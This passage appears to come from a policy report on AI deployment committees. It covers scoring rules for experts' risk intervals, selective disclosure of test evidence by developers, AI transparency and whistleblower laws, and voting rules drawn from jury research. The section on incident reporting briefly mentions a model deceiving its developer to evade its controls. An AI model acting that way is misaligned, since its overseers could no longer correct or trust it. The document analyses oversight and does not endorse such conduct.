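### Worst-case and Hurwicz scores

Earlier proposals build one fixed way of resolving the interval into the score. Fröhlich and Williamson (2024), in *Scoring Rules and Calibration for Imprecise Probabilities*, use the worst case. Konek (2019), in *IP Scoring Rules*, wants to justify imprecise probabilities by their accuracy and derives a family of scores that depends on a Hurwicz weight.

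The table compares these approaches for an expert whose honest interval is 50% to 70%. The committee turns her report into a single probability using the method in the first column and pays her according to the quadratic score. The comparison is simplified and doesn't reproduce either paper's formulas.

| Method | Probability used for payment | Other reports that pay as much |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 50% | 50%; 30% to 90% |
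| Hurwicz, weight 0.75 on the worst case | 55% | 55%; 52% to 64% |
| Midpoint | 60% | 60%; 40% to 80% |

Changing the Hurwicz weight changes which reports tie with the honest one, but it never eliminates the ties. Singh and colleagues apply their negative result to Konek's scores because the Hurwicz rule respects agreement. The weight also matters because, as *Chancy Accuracy and Imprecise Credence* points out, only some combinations of accuracy measure and decision rule favour imprecise beliefs. A committee that picks the wrong combination may push its experts towards false precision.

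### Drawing the rule after the report

The ties disappear if the expert doesn't know which rule the committee will use. In the final version of the procedure, the committee publishes a probability distribution over rules, takes the expert's report, and then draws a rule at random from that distribution. Each rule puts a fixed weight on each end of the interval, and the distribution must cover every possible weighting. Singh and colleagues prove that under this procedure an honest interval is strictly better than any other report, if each probability has its own best action.

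The expert whose interval is 50% to 70% is again paid by the quadratic score, and the committee draws the weight at random, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. If she reports a flat 60%, the committee uses 60% whatever weight it draws. When the draw puts all the weight on the bottom of the interval, she judges her expected payment using 50%, so her report is 10 points too high. When it puts all the weight on the top, she uses 70%, so her report is 10 points too low. Her report is exactly right only when the two ends have equal weight.

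If an expert misstates the bottom of the interval by *x* and the top by *y*, her expected penalty goes up by (*x*² + *xy* + *y*²)/3, which is zero only if she reports both ends honestly.

| Report | Extra expected penalty | Expected cost if full pay is $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% to 70% | 0 | $0 |
| 60% | 0.0033 | $33 |
| 40% to 80% | 0.0033 | $33 |
| 50% | 0.0133 | $133 |
| 0% to 100% | 0.0633 | $633 |

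A simulation by Singh and colleagues shows the same pattern for an expert who believes 40% to 60%. Reporting a flat 50% tied with the honest interval for the highest expected score when equal weights were announced in advance, but the honest interval alone scored highest when the weight was drawn at random.

The reward for honesty is small, though. An expert who believes the range is 50% to 70% but reports only the midpoint, 60%, loses $33 of an expected payment of about $7,600. For a yes-or-no question, the committee can triple that loss by tossing a coin to pick one end of the range instead of drawing from all the weights, because 60% is then always 10 points off.

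The theorem's main assumption is that experts let the coin toss settle their indecision. An expert whose interval runs from 50% to 70% has to treat 50% as the true probability if the coin selects the bottom and 70% if it selects the top, even though the toss gives her no evidence about the model. An expert who settles her indecision by averaging will instead treat 60% as the true probability either way and report a flat 60%. One who goes by the worst case over the whole procedure will report a flat 50%. A committee can't easily check whether its experts meet the assumption.

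### What a deployment committee would have to accept

A committee with three options cannot meet the condition that each probability has its own best action. In the running example, an honest report of 0.2 to 0.6 leads to full release in about 65% of draws and to staged release in the rest. A report of 0.3 to about 0.55 leads to the same option as the honest report at every draw, so it pays the expert the same amount. A committee that can release the model to any share of users comes closer to meeting the condition. If harm grows with the square of that share, the best share is 62.5% when the bad state has a probability of 0.5 and about 27% when it has a probability of 0.7. But below a probability of about 0.38, releasing to everyone is always best, so the expert has no reason to distinguish between the lower probabilities.

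More seriously, the random draw can override the committee's preferred choice. A committee that goes by the worst average would choose staged release in this example, but the draw would make it release the model to everyone about two times in three. Few people would accept that as a way to keep an expert honest. The committee could give its preferred rule most of the probability and leave only 5% for a random weight, but that would also shrink the expert's incentive to be honest. In the quadratic example, if the preferred rule uses only the top of the interval, an expert who believes 50% to 70% but reports a flat 70% would lose about $7.

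The committee would do better to use the draw only to calculate the expert's pay and to choose the option in the usual way. The quadratic score depends only on a report, a weight and an outcome, so the committee never has to act on the rule it draws. This works only if the outcome becomes known whichever option the committee adopts.

Scoring rules usually give experts too little incentive to be honest about the worst risks. Suppose an expert believes that a release has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe but reports 0.01%. Under the quadratic score, the lie costs her on average about $1 out of $10,000, and 99 times out of 100 she ends up with slightly more than if she had been honest. The logarithmic score, which is also strictly proper, sets the penalty at minus the logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened. The same lie raises her expected penalty by about 65% under this score,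 compared with 1% under the quadratic score. But nearly all of the punishment comes after a catastrophe, when she may be unable to pay and the committee may have more urgent work than collecting the penalty. A long record doesn't help much either, because even if every release had a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, there would be a 36% chance of 20 releases in a row without one.

If a committee withholds a model, nobody can observe what would have happened after a release. De Finetti's theory allows for *called-off* forecasts, which are scored only if some condition is met, such as the committee releasing the model. Seidenfeld and colleagues note that if the forecaster is certain the condition will fail, the score gives her no reason to prefer one forecast to another. A committee has a further problem because the forecast itself may determine whether the condition is met. Suppose an expert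 thinks a release has a 60% chance of causing a serious incident, so that she expects $7,600 from an honest forecast. If the committee pays a flat $8,000 whenever it withholds the model, she gains by exaggerating the danger enough to prevent the release. If it pays $7,000, she gains by understating the danger. No single flat payment removes these incentives for every expert, because one who believes the chance is 50% expects $7,500 and one who believes it is 10% expects $9,100.

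Paying experts a share of the value avoids this problem, because withholding is worth 0 on the committee's scale and earns only the fixed fee. But reports of 85% and 100% would both lead to withholding and earn the same fee, and nobody would find out which was closer to the truth.

All of this assumes that the expert's only stake is the payment. On a scale of $10,000, misstating a single probability by 20 points costs the expert $400, so a $500 bonus for getting the model deployed would outweigh the loss.

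### Nearer outcomes that a committee could score

Later test results are probably the most useful substitute, because they arrive whether or not the committee releases the model. OpenAI confirmed Astra's Critical rating less than four weeks after announcing that it could not rule that rating out, so an expert who had estimated the probability of confirmation within a month could soon have been scored. A committee could also ask experts whether an outside team will get past the safeguards within 100 hours of work, or whether better tools will bring the model above a stated threshold.

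Incident counts can serve the same purpose during a staged release. "More than ten confirmed cases of serious misuse in the first 90 days" is a yes-or-no event, so the committee can apply the quadratic score directly. If the committee withholds the model, it calls off the forecast, and the problem of the flat payment returns. To limit this problem, the committee can pay for the incident forecast only after it has chosen staged release, and use forecasts from other experts to make that choice.

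With many such questions, the committee can also check *calibration* by comparing forecasts with how often the events occur. If an expert gives 50% to 70% for each of 40 events, about 20 to 28 of them should happen, allowing for luck. An expert who always says 0% to 100% passes this check without knowing anything, so a well-calibrated record of wide intervals is not proof of skill. Good scores and good calibration go together for single probabilities, but Fröhlich and Williamson found that they can conflict for imprecise forecasts, as reported by Singh and colleagues.

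Because the random draw pays so little for an honest width, a committee would do better to pay for single probabilities on these nearer questions and ask for the intervals separately, without payment. An expert then has no financial reason to narrow her interval, but also none to think hard about it. Her record on the nearer questions can help the committee decide how seriously to take her other judgments. It is weaker evidence about her judgments of catastrophes, because someone who predicts test scores well may know little about what a determined attacker would do.

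The committee also has to settle the wording of each question before anyone forecasts, and someone with no stake in the scores should count the incidents. If the developer's staff are among the experts and also decide what counts as a confirmed incident, they can improve their scores by recording fewer incidents.

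## A developer that chooses what evidence to show

Scoring rules and medians are meant to deal with people who report something they don't believe. A developer can mislead a committee without doing that, because it holds most of the evidence about its own model and can steer the choice by showing some true results and leaving out others.

### When silence counts as bad news

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a classic argument in 1981 that this tactic should fail. Suppose one test determines what full release is worth. The result could be 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40, and the committee considers all five equally likely. The developer knows the result and wants the committee's estimate to be as high as possible. It can withhold the result but can't forge one.

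If the committee took silence to mean the average, 20, a developer with a 30 or 40 would gain by showing it. Silence would then mean 0, 10 or 20, which average 10, so a developer with a 20 would show it too. That would leave 0 and 10, which average 5, so a developer with a 10 would also show it. Only a developer with a 0 would have nothing to gain, so the committee can read silence as 0. Economists call this *unravelling*.

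The committee has to know that the result exists. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the developer never ran the test, in which case the best estimate is still 20. A developer with a result of 0 or 10 can then pass for one that has no result. When a developer shows no result, the expected value is about 15.7, so developers show results of 20 or more and hide the rest.

The committee must also be able to verify the evidence, including how many attempts produced it. If a safeguard passes a test 30% of the time, it has a 97% chance of passing at least once in ten runs. A developer could then show one genuine pass and omit the other nine runs without forging anything. Finally, the committee must know which result the developer wants. If a company wants an excuse to delay a launch, its silence would suggest that the results were good rather than bad.

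### True data that reverse the choice

Unravelling concerns evidence about the option the developer wants, but a developer can also hide good news about the alternative. *Identification Design* (Rosenthal, 2026) models a researcher who knows the full data and decides how much detail to give a policymaker. Whatever she discloses must be accurate, and the policymaker knows exactly how it relates to the full data. He has no prior probabilities and applies maximin, choosing the option with the best worst case across all the explanations that fit what he has seen.

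Rosenthal's example is a medical treatment. Scaled to a population of 100 patients in two groups, the full data are as follows.

| | Patients | Good outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1, untreated | 40 | 0 |
| Group 1, treated | 10 | 0 |
| Group 2, untreated | 10 | 5 |
| Group 2, treated | 40 | 10 |

Within each group, whether patients received the treatment was unrelated to how they would respond to it. Nobody in the first group does well, with or without treatment. In the second group, half of the untreated patients and a quarter of the treated ones do well. Each group is half the population, so the average outcome is 0.25 if nobody is treated and 0.125 if everybody is. A policymaker with the full data decides against treatment.

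Suppose the researcher discloses only the totals, without breaking them down by group. Of 50 untreated patients, 5 did well, and of 50 treated patients, 10 did. The policymaker knows this comparison may be unfair, because doctors may have chosen whom to treat, so he looks at the worst cases. For treatment, the worst case is that almost everyone it could help has already received it. Treating the whole population would then produce only the 10 good outcomes already seen, an average of 0.10. By the same reasoning, the worst case without treatment is 0.05. The policymaker chooses treatment, although every number he saw was true and he was as cautious as he could be.

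A developer could produce the same pattern by testing a new model mostly on users with easy tasks and the old model mostly on users with hard tasks, then publishing a single success rate for each model.

### Why hiding one result can be enough

The researcher can do even better by disclosing more. Suppose she publishes the whole table except how many of the ten untreated patients in the second group did well. The policymaker can now work out that treatment is worth exactly 0.125, while no treatment could be worth anything from 0, if none of the ten did well, to 0.5, if all of them did. Judged by worst cases, treatment is now better by a wider margin than before. The researcher has disclosed six of the table's seven independent facts. There are seven because the table has eight categories of patient (two groups, treated or not, good outcome or bad) and their shares must add up to 1.

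Knowing her motives doesn't help either. Suppose the policymaker knows that she wants everyone treated. The full data would favour treatment if two or fewer of the ten did well, and no treatment if three or more did. She gets her way by withholding the number, whatever it is, so he learns nothing about it from her silence. A researcher with favourable data loses nothing by keeping quiet, so unravelling never starts. Rosenthal proves that whenever a disclosure leads to a certain choice, it would have led to the same choice under every explanation that fits the disclosure.

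This depends on how the policymaker treats gaps. A Bayesian who thought every number from 0 to 10 equally likely would value no treatment at 0.25 and choose it. A committee could instead announce beforehand that it will fill any gap with the value least favourable to the option the developer wants. It would then assume that all ten patients did well and refuse the treatment, so a researcher with a low number would have to show it. But the committee can apply this policy only to results it knows are missing.

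### When every option can be induced

Rosenthal calls a decision problem *manipulable* if, whatever the truth is, a researcher can lead the policymaker to any option the researcher likes with some accurate disclosure. The main theorem is that a problem is manipulable exactly when all options, including random mixtures, have the same worst-case payoff before any disclosure. In such problems, the researcher never needs to hide more than one independent fact.

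For one half of the proof, suppose option A is really worth 3 and option B can never be worth less than 5. An accurate disclosure never rules out the truth, so A's worst case stays at 3 or below, while B's stays at 5 or above. No accurate disclosure can therefore make a maximin policymaker choose A.

For the other half, suppose all the worst cases equal 0. A mixture that gives every option some chance must also have a worst case of 0. Since no option can be worth less than 0, some single explanation must make every option worth 0 at once. If the researcher hides only the difference between that explanation and the truth, all the options tie, and Rosenthal assumes that ties are broken in the researcher's favour. In medical examples the researcher rarely needs this assumption, because she can usually make her preferred treatment the outright winner, as she did above.

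Treatments meet the theorem's condition because, before seeing any data, the policymaker can't rule out that each of them gives everyone the worst outcome. The theorem assumes there is no sampling error, so a larger trial would not solve the problem.

### Committees that minimise regret

In an appendix, Rosenthal asks whether the result still holds if the policymaker uses minimax regret. A weaker form of it holds if he must give everyone the same treatment. The researcher can choose to disclose nothing useful, which leaves every treatment with the same maximum regret, and the tie is resolved in her favor.

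If the policymaker can mix treatments, the result no longer holds. Suppose her favourite treatment gives everyone the worst outcome and the other gives everyone the best. Whatever she discloses, he can't rule out the truth, so the largest regret of her favourite is the whole distance from worst to best. Giving each treatment a 50% chance limits the largest regret to half that distance, so he won't choose hers outright. Rosenthal points out that real policymakers seldom randomise. A deployment committee has more scope to mix, because it can sometimes release a model to a share of users.

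The table applies the two rules to the medical example. The regret calculations are new.

| Disclosure | Maximin | Minimax regret, same for all | Minimax regret, shares allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full data | Treat nobody | Treat nobody | Treat nobody |
| Totals only | Treat everybody | Treat everybody | Treat 55% |
| All but one result | Treat everybody | Treat nobody | Treat 25% |

If the developer shows only totals, treatment could turn out 0.45 worse than no treatment or 0.55 better, so a minimax-regret committee chooses treatment, the same mistake a maximin committee makes. If the developer hides one result, treatment could be 0.375 worse but at most 0.125 better, so a minimax-regret committee that must give all patients the same option correctly chooses no treatment. Dividing the patients between the two options limits the harm in the second row but causes some in the third, where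 no one should be treated.

### A status quo with a known value

The three options in the running example have unequal worst cases (0, −10 and −80), so a developer can't always get the option it wants from a maximin committee.

Suppose staged release is really worth −5 on average and withholding is worth 0. The developer can show any true evidence, but the worst case for staged release will never rise above −5. True evidence therefore can't lead a maximin committee that knows the value of withholding to approve a release that is worse than withholding. This is an argument for maximin, which otherwise favours doing nothing to an unreasonable degree. The midpoint rule doesn't give a committee this protection. If the developer discloses nothing, staged release still scores 15 and the committee approves it. A minimax-regret committee also approves it if withholding is the only alternative.

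The protection doesn't cover the choice between two kinds of release. Suppose staged release is actually worth 15 and full release 10. The developer proves the figure for full release but gives no evidence about staged release, so as far as the committee knows, staged release could be worth −10. The committee compares worst cases of 0 for withholding the model, −10 for staged release and 10 for full release, and releases the model to everyone. The protection also doesn't work against someone who wants the model withheld. An evaluator with ties to a rival developer could hold back every reassuring result, and a maximin committee would then withhold the model.

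The committee must also know the value of withholding, not just set it to 0. Suppose the committee thinks withholding could be worth as little as −20 because users might switch to a careless rival. The developer has evidence that the rival is far from launching, which would make withholding worth 0, but doesn't disclose it. The developer then proves that staged release is worth −5. The committee compares −20 with −5 and approves a harmful release. Evidence about what happens without the model should therefore come from somebody other than the developer.

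The protection also fails if nobody on the committee has thought of the danger that makes staged release worth −5.

### Promises about what happens after release

Developers disclose plans as well as test results, and true statements about plans can also mislead. *Strategic disclosure and epistemic manipulation in extensive games* (Artemov and Prud'homme, 2026) studies a maximin player whose opponent can make binding promises about later moves.

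Suppose a committee must choose between two release plans, and the developer decides afterwards how to carry out the chosen one. The first plan will be worth 0 or 2 to the committee, and the second 1 or 3. If the developer promises nothing, the committee chooses the second plan because it guarantees at least 1, and the developer's own interests then lead it to carry out the version worth 3. But the developer would earn more from the first plan, so it truthfully promises to carry out the version of that plan worth 2. This raises the first plan's guarantee from 0 to 2, so the committee chooses it and gets 2 instead of 3.

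A developer can't always change the committee's choice by making promises, because a promise does so only if it rules out the outcome that was keeping the guarantee low. Artemov and Prud'homme prove that if each side makes *n* two-way decisions in turn, the developer needs at most *n* promises to reach any outcome that promises can bring about. With three decisions each, there are 64 possible outcomes and three promises are enough. A gradual rollout, in which the committee and the developer take turns deciding, has much the same structure.

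The committee can defend itself by asking the developer for the same commitments under every option. If the developer also had to say how it would carry out the second plan, the committee would compare 3 with 2 and choose correctly.

### Fixing the tests in advance

Medicine and economics have long had to deal with researchers who choose what to report. Rosenthal cites a review of studies covering 3,140 clinical trials, which found discrepancies in how researchers reported their use of control variables in 46% to 82% of the relevant trials. The main response has been to make researchers commit in advance. A 2007 US law requires sponsors of many trials to register them, along with the outcomes they will measure, within 21 days of enrolling the first patient. In one economics study Rosenthal mentions, a preregistered plan ruled out analyses that would have made the same programme look either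 helpful or harmful.

In Rosenthal's model, a commitment of this kind stops the researcher from choosing what to disclose after seeing the data. It also gives the committee a list of the results that should exist, so the committee can notice when one is missing and can again treat silence as bad news. If the researcher had promised to report outcomes for all four kinds of patient, she could not have left one out unnoticed. The commitment helps less if the developer has already run the tests privately and then registers the ones its model passed, so somebody else should choose at least some of the tests.

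Existing rules partly limit a developer's choice of what evidence to show. The EU's code of practice, whose text is in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, commits developers that sign it to describe and justify their criteria for acceptable risk in advance. They must also complete a full risk assessment before putting a model on the market. OpenAI sets the scores that indicate a model may have crossed a capability threshold before it runs the tests, but then decides whether the model has crossed it through a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. Judgement is useful when a test turns out to be flawed, but it also allows the company to explain away an unwelcome score. A committee could accept judgement that raises a model's risk rating after the tests, but require new tests before anyone lowers it.

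### Reporting every result

A duty to report all results would prevent the researcher from publishing only six of the seven facts. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act imposes a weaker duty. Under the law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a large frontier developer, defined as one with annual revenue above $500 million, must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results by the time it releases a new frontier model. The law doesn't say how detailed a summary must be, and even the totals in the medical example were an accurate summary.

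The rules on redaction are better designed. A developer may remove material to protect trade secrets or public safety, for instance, but it generally has to describe what kind of material it removed and why, and must keep the full version for five years. Readers therefore know that something is missing, which they wouldn't know if the developer left a result out of a summary.

European regulators can see more of a developer's evidence than the public can. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, a developer that signs the code sends a report on the model's risks to the EU's AI Office before releasing it, and publishes summarised versions only "as necessary". A committee inside the regulator could therefore read the full report, but an outside board would have to negotiate for it.

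California requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. A model that deceives its developer to get around its controls can count as such an incident, but not if it does so in a test designed to provoke that behaviour. The test results that matter most before a release therefore fall under the duty to publish summaries, not the duty to report incidents.

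Even a duty to report every result covers only tests that somebody has run. It may also discourage a developer from running a test that could go badly. If the committee decides which tests are compulsory and treats a missing test as a failure, the developer gains nothing by skipping it.

### Letting outsiders test the model

Outside testers can produce evidence that the developer never had or would not have shown. The developer then no longer decides alone what the committee can learn, which addresses the part of the problem that commitments and reporting duties leave open. Outside testing also lets the committee verify results, which unravelling requires.

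The EU code goes furthest on access. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises its terms. Signatories must have qualified independent evaluators assess their models and give those evaluators adequate access, which can include the model's internal activations, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. A developer can skip the outside assessment if its model is comparable to one already shown to be safe, or if the developer can't find evaluators after reasonable efforts. The first exception gives the developer a reason to describe a new model as a small change from the old one.

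California requires large developers to describe how they use third parties and how much those parties were involved in an assessment, but does not require them to use any. OpenAI says in its framework only that it "may" seek outside input. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the California law provides no systematic way to check compliance and so relies on journalists, whistleblowers and the state's attorney general. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and co-authors (2026), defends the law as a first step that generates evidence for later policy, but agrees that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models.

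Illinois has gone further with a law of July 2026, the first in a US state to require yearly independent audits, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. The audits begin in 2028 and check whether a developer follows its own safety framework. An auditor could discover that a developer skipped a test it had promised to run, but not that the framework omitted an important test.

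Access also carries risk, since every additional person who can examine an unprotected model is another possible source of leaks. But an outsider who sees only what the developer selects is in the same position as Rosenthal's policymaker. METR could fault Anthropic's risk report as inadequate for ruling out misalignment partly because METR had more information than the published version contained.

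### Penalties for misleading statements

Everything Rosenthal's researcher discloses is true, so a ban on false statements would not apply to her, but a ban on misleading statements might. California's state code, as published by Counsel Stack (2025), prohibits a frontier developer from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. It also prohibits a large developer from making such a statement about whether it follows its own framework.

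The ban doesn't apply to statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, and a developer could argue that publishing totals is normal practice. "Catastrophic risk" covers only certain incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property, so a misleading claim about medical advice would usually fall outside it. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, which applies only to large developers and can't exceed $1 million per violation. A company with annual revenue at the $500 million threshold takes in that much in under 18 hours. If a misleading summary brought its launch forward by a week and carried a one-in-ten chance of a single fine, the expected penalty would be at most $100,000, or less than two hours of revenue.

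The AI Act itself bans misleading statements, though none of the ten commitments in the EU code's safety chapter does. Article 101, as adopted in 2024, lets the European Commission fine a developer of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. "Incomplete" matters most here because it could cover a researcher who answers a question with six facts out of seven. The Commission's enforcement powers, including requests for information and for access to models, start on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

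### Employees who know what is missing

A penalty for hiding test results won't deter a developer if outsiders never learn that the results exist. Without revealing what a test found, employees can tell the committee that the developer ran it. The committee can then ask for the result and treat a refusal as bad news.

California protects some of the people who could do this. A developer may not retaliate against a "covered employee" who reports a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the transparency law. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports, update the person who made the report each month on the investigation, and share the reports every quarter with officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing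 evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

Covered employees, however, include only those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who sees an alarming result has to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. The AI law protects reports to the attorney general, federal authorities, and people inside the company with authority over the employee or the power to investigate, but not to an outside deployment board.

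The EU code treats whistleblowing as part of a healthy "risk culture". The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025) lists the code's examples, which include telling workers about the company's whistleblower policy every year and publishing that policy. The experts who chaired the drafting of the code's safety chapter thought existing legal protection for whistleblowers was too limited, and recommended that the AI Office set up its own channel for anonymous reports about AI.

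Even without better laws, a committee can refuse to review a model until the developer agrees to let any employee or contractor tell the committee, in confidence, that a test took place.

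## Votes, vetoes and discussion

A committee can skip pooling and vote, with each member relying on the evidence they have seen. Even members who share the same aims, have no stake in the result, and have each examined the model privately may vote against their own evidence. A rule that requires everyone's consent gives them the most reason to do so.

### What must be true if one vote decides

Take a committee of six that releases a model only if all six vote for release. Before anyone looks, the model is as likely to be dangerous as safe. Each member runs a separate test that gives the right answer 80% of the time. Releasing a dangerous model is nine times as bad as withholding a safe one, so the members want to release it only if they are at least 90% sure that it is safe. (In the running example, where full release could lose 80 or gain 100, 44% would be enough.)

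One member's test gives a warning, which on its own leaves a 20% chance that the model is safe. Suppose the other five vote as their tests suggest. Because a single vote to withhold blocks release, her vote matters only if all five vote for release, which would mean five reassuring results and one warning. Each reassuring result multiplies the odds of safety by four and each warning divides them by four, so the odds would be 256 to 1, a 99.6% chance that the model is safe, and she should vote for release.

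*Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) applies this reasoning to juries, with conviction in place of release. Economists call a vote *pivotal* when it decides the outcome. In Kellogg Insight's *Judging the Jury Vote*, Feddersen explains that a juror who reasons this way in effect leaves the decision to the group, which has more information than she does.

But every member can reason like this. If everyone ignored warnings, the other five votes would contain no information, and a member with a warning would be back at 20%. So the outcome must lie in between.

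### The equilibrium under unanimity

In an equilibrium, no member can do better by changing only her own vote. Here, members with reassuring results always vote for release, and members with warnings do so with probability *s*. Each member then votes for release with probability 0.8 + 0.2*s* if the model is safe and 0.2 + 0.8*s* if it is dangerous.

A member with a warning is willing to vote either way only if, when her vote is pivotal, the odds of safety are exactly 9 to 1. Her own warning makes them 1 to 4, and the five votes for release raise them:

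¼ × [(0.8 + 0.2*s*)/(0.2 + 0.8*s*)]⁵ = 9.

The ratio in brackets must therefore be the fifth root of 36, about 2.05, which gives *s* ≈ 0.27. For *n* members whose tests have accuracy *r*, the ¼ becomes (1 − *r*)/*r* and the power becomes *n* − 1.

The table compares the resulting error rates with those under less demanding rules. The middle two rows assume that members vote strategically. With four votes needed, honest voting is an equilibrium. A member with a warning then casts the deciding vote when three others vote for release and two don't. Counting her warning, the evidence is split evenly, so she should vote to withhold.

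| Votes needed out of six | Chance of releasing a dangerous model | Chance of withholding a safe model |
|---|---|---|
| Six, if everyone voted honestly | 0.006% | 74% |
| Six | 0.53% | 61% |
| Five | 0.33% | 32% |
| Four | 1.7% | 10% |

Requiring one vote fewer than unanimity makes the committee less likely both to release a dangerous model and to withhold a safe one. The case against unanimity is stronger in larger committees. With 12 members, a committee that requires unanimity releases a dangerous model 0.69% of the time and withholds a safe one 65% of the time. If seven votes are enough, those figures are 0.39% and 1.9%. As the committee grows without limit, the rate of releasing a dangerous model rises towards 0.84% under unanimity, while both error rates fall towards zero under a majority rule.

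The members aren't to blame for this. Andrew McLennan proved in 1998 that when members share the same aims, their best joint way of voting is always an equilibrium. Under a unanimity rule, it is sensible for members to vote for release after some warnings, because honest voting would block nearly three-quarters of safe models. The committee should instead work out how many reassuring results would justify a release if everyone could see all the results, and require that many votes. Here that number is four, at which point the model is 94% likely to be safe. If members needed to be 99.9% sure, the number would be six, and unanimity would be the right rule.

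### Talking before the vote

In this model, members vote without speaking to each other, which few real committees do. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan 2000) adds discussion and the possibility of a mistrial, both features of real juries. Either one makes honest voting an equilibrium under fairly general conditions, and unanimity is then the best rule for avoiding mistakes.

Suppose the six members hold a straw poll on their test results before they vote. If four or more report reassuring results, everyone is at least 94% sure that the model is safe, and all six vote for release. Otherwise all six vote to withhold. The unanimity rule then has the same error rates as the four-vote rule. Nobody gains by lying in the poll, because a member's report changes the outcome only when exactly three of the other five report reassuring results, and every member wants the count to be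 accurate in that case.

The members don't all have to be equally cautious. Anyone whose required confidence is between 50% and 94% will ask for four reassuring results. But suppose one member insists on 97%, so she needs five, and she can veto a release. Her veto gives a colleague who has a warning a reason to hide it, even though warnings are the evidence she most wants to see. The colleague's report matters when four of the other five results are reassuring, and in that case the colleague wants a release that the cautious member would block.

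Deimen, Ketelaar and Le Quement (2013), in *Consistency and Communication in Committees*, describe Coughlan's result that members cannot all share their information honestly if they might disagree once they know everything. They show that this result depends partly on how evidence is modelled. When their model allows for how consistent a member's information is, members can often share everything honestly and still disagree afterwards.

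Under a mistrial rule, a committee of six releases the system if all six members vote for release, withholds it if all six vote to withhold, and otherwise orders a new round of tests. A member with a warning is now pivotal in two cases. If the other five all vote for release, her vote to withhold causes another round. If the other five all vote to withhold, her vote for release does. Given her warning, the second case is four times as likely as the first (26% against 6.6%). If another round is equally bad in either case, she therefore votes honestly, which means voting to withhold.

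About 74% of rounds would end without a verdict. If the committee ran new tests for each round, it would need nearly four rounds on average to reach a decision, but that decision would be wrong only about once in 4,000 cases. The committee gets this benefit only if it gathers new evidence after a disagreement. If it calls a failed vote "no verdict" and withholds the model indefinitely, it is still applying the original unanimity rule.

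Discussion also makes the choice among other voting rules matter less. Gerardi and Yariv, in *Deliberative voting* (2007), show that once members can talk freely, every rule except the two that require unanimity (to convict or to acquit) allows the same set of equilibrium outcomes. *Deliberation and Voting Rules* explains why. Suppose members talk, settle on an option and all vote for it. Whether the rule needs four votes or five, as long as it needs fewer than all of them, no single member can change the result by voting differently, so nobody has a reason to.

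The theorem shows which outcomes are possible, including one where everyone ignores the evidence and votes to withhold, but not which one a committee will reach. The theorem also relies on members voting for an option they may dislike because they are sure their colleagues will vote for it. A member who thinks one or two colleagues might vote differently has a reason to vote for what she wants, and then the number of votes required matters again.

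### Experiments with juries

People do vote against their own evidence under unanimity, but their groups make fewer dangerous mistakes than the theory predicts. In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000), Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey put people in groups of three or six that decided by majority or unanimity, with or without discussion. Under unanimity, many participants voted for the equivalent of conviction when their private information pointed to innocence. Yet unanimity led to fewer wrongful convictions than majority rule, the opposite of what Feddersen and Pesendorfer predict.

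A later experiment, reported in *Unanimous Jury Voting with an Ambiguous Likelihood* (Fabrizi, Lippert and colleagues, 2019), helps explain this. In groups of six, 192 students at the University of Auckland each saw one ball and then voted on whether an urn was mostly red or mostly blue. A group chose red only if all six members voted for it. Wrongly choosing red cost each member NZ$9, and wrongly choosing blue cost each NZ$1. These stakes match the example above, with red as release and a blue ball as a warning.

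When the ball's colour was right 80% of the time, students who saw blue voted red 24.4% of the time, close to the 27% in the example. At 70% accuracy they did so 16.6% of the time, and the same formula gives 15%. But under the theory, everyone who sees red should also vote red, and only 68.5% did at 80% accuracy and 43.9% at 70%. This reluctance matters a lot when a group needs six red votes to choose red. At 80% accuracy, a student facing a red urn voted red about 60% of the time, so the chance of six such votes is under 5%. No group chose red when the urn was blue, but groups failed to choose red when the urn was red in 94.8% of cases at 80% accuracy and in every case at 70%.

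For a deployment committee, the more realistic worry may therefore be that requiring unanimity would block almost every release. These groups did about as well as they would have by always choosing blue.

### When members know only a set of probabilities

Now suppose the members know only that their tests are between 60% and 80% accurate, and they judge each vote by its worst expected result. Fabrizi and colleagues show that this can restore honest voting. Either vote has its worst expected result when accuracy is lowest, so a member acts as if accuracy were 60%. Five reassuring results and one warning then make the model only 84% likely to be safe. That is below 90%, so she follows her own warning and votes to withhold.

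In the six-member example, honest voting is an equilibrium whenever the lowest plausible accuracy is below about 63%. Honest voting is harder to sustain in bigger groups, and with 12 members the limit falls to about 55%. Uncertainty can still make a large difference in the bigger group. Fabrizi and colleagues calculate that 12 members who know their accuracy is 75% vote honestly only if they must be more than 99.998% sure before they convict. If the members know only that the evidence is better than chance, they vote honestly with any threshold above 50%.

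Honest voting under a unanimity rule can still lead to poor decisions. If the tests were really 80% accurate, honest voting would cut the risk of releasing a dangerous model to 0.006% but raise the share of safe models withheld from 61% to 74%.

The Auckland experiment included two treatments with uncertain accuracy. The table shows how often students voted red, overall and among those whose earlier bets showed an aversion to unknown odds.

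| Accuracy | All, after blue | All, after red | Averse, after blue | Averse, after red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 16.6% | 43.9% | 27.4% | 47.1% |
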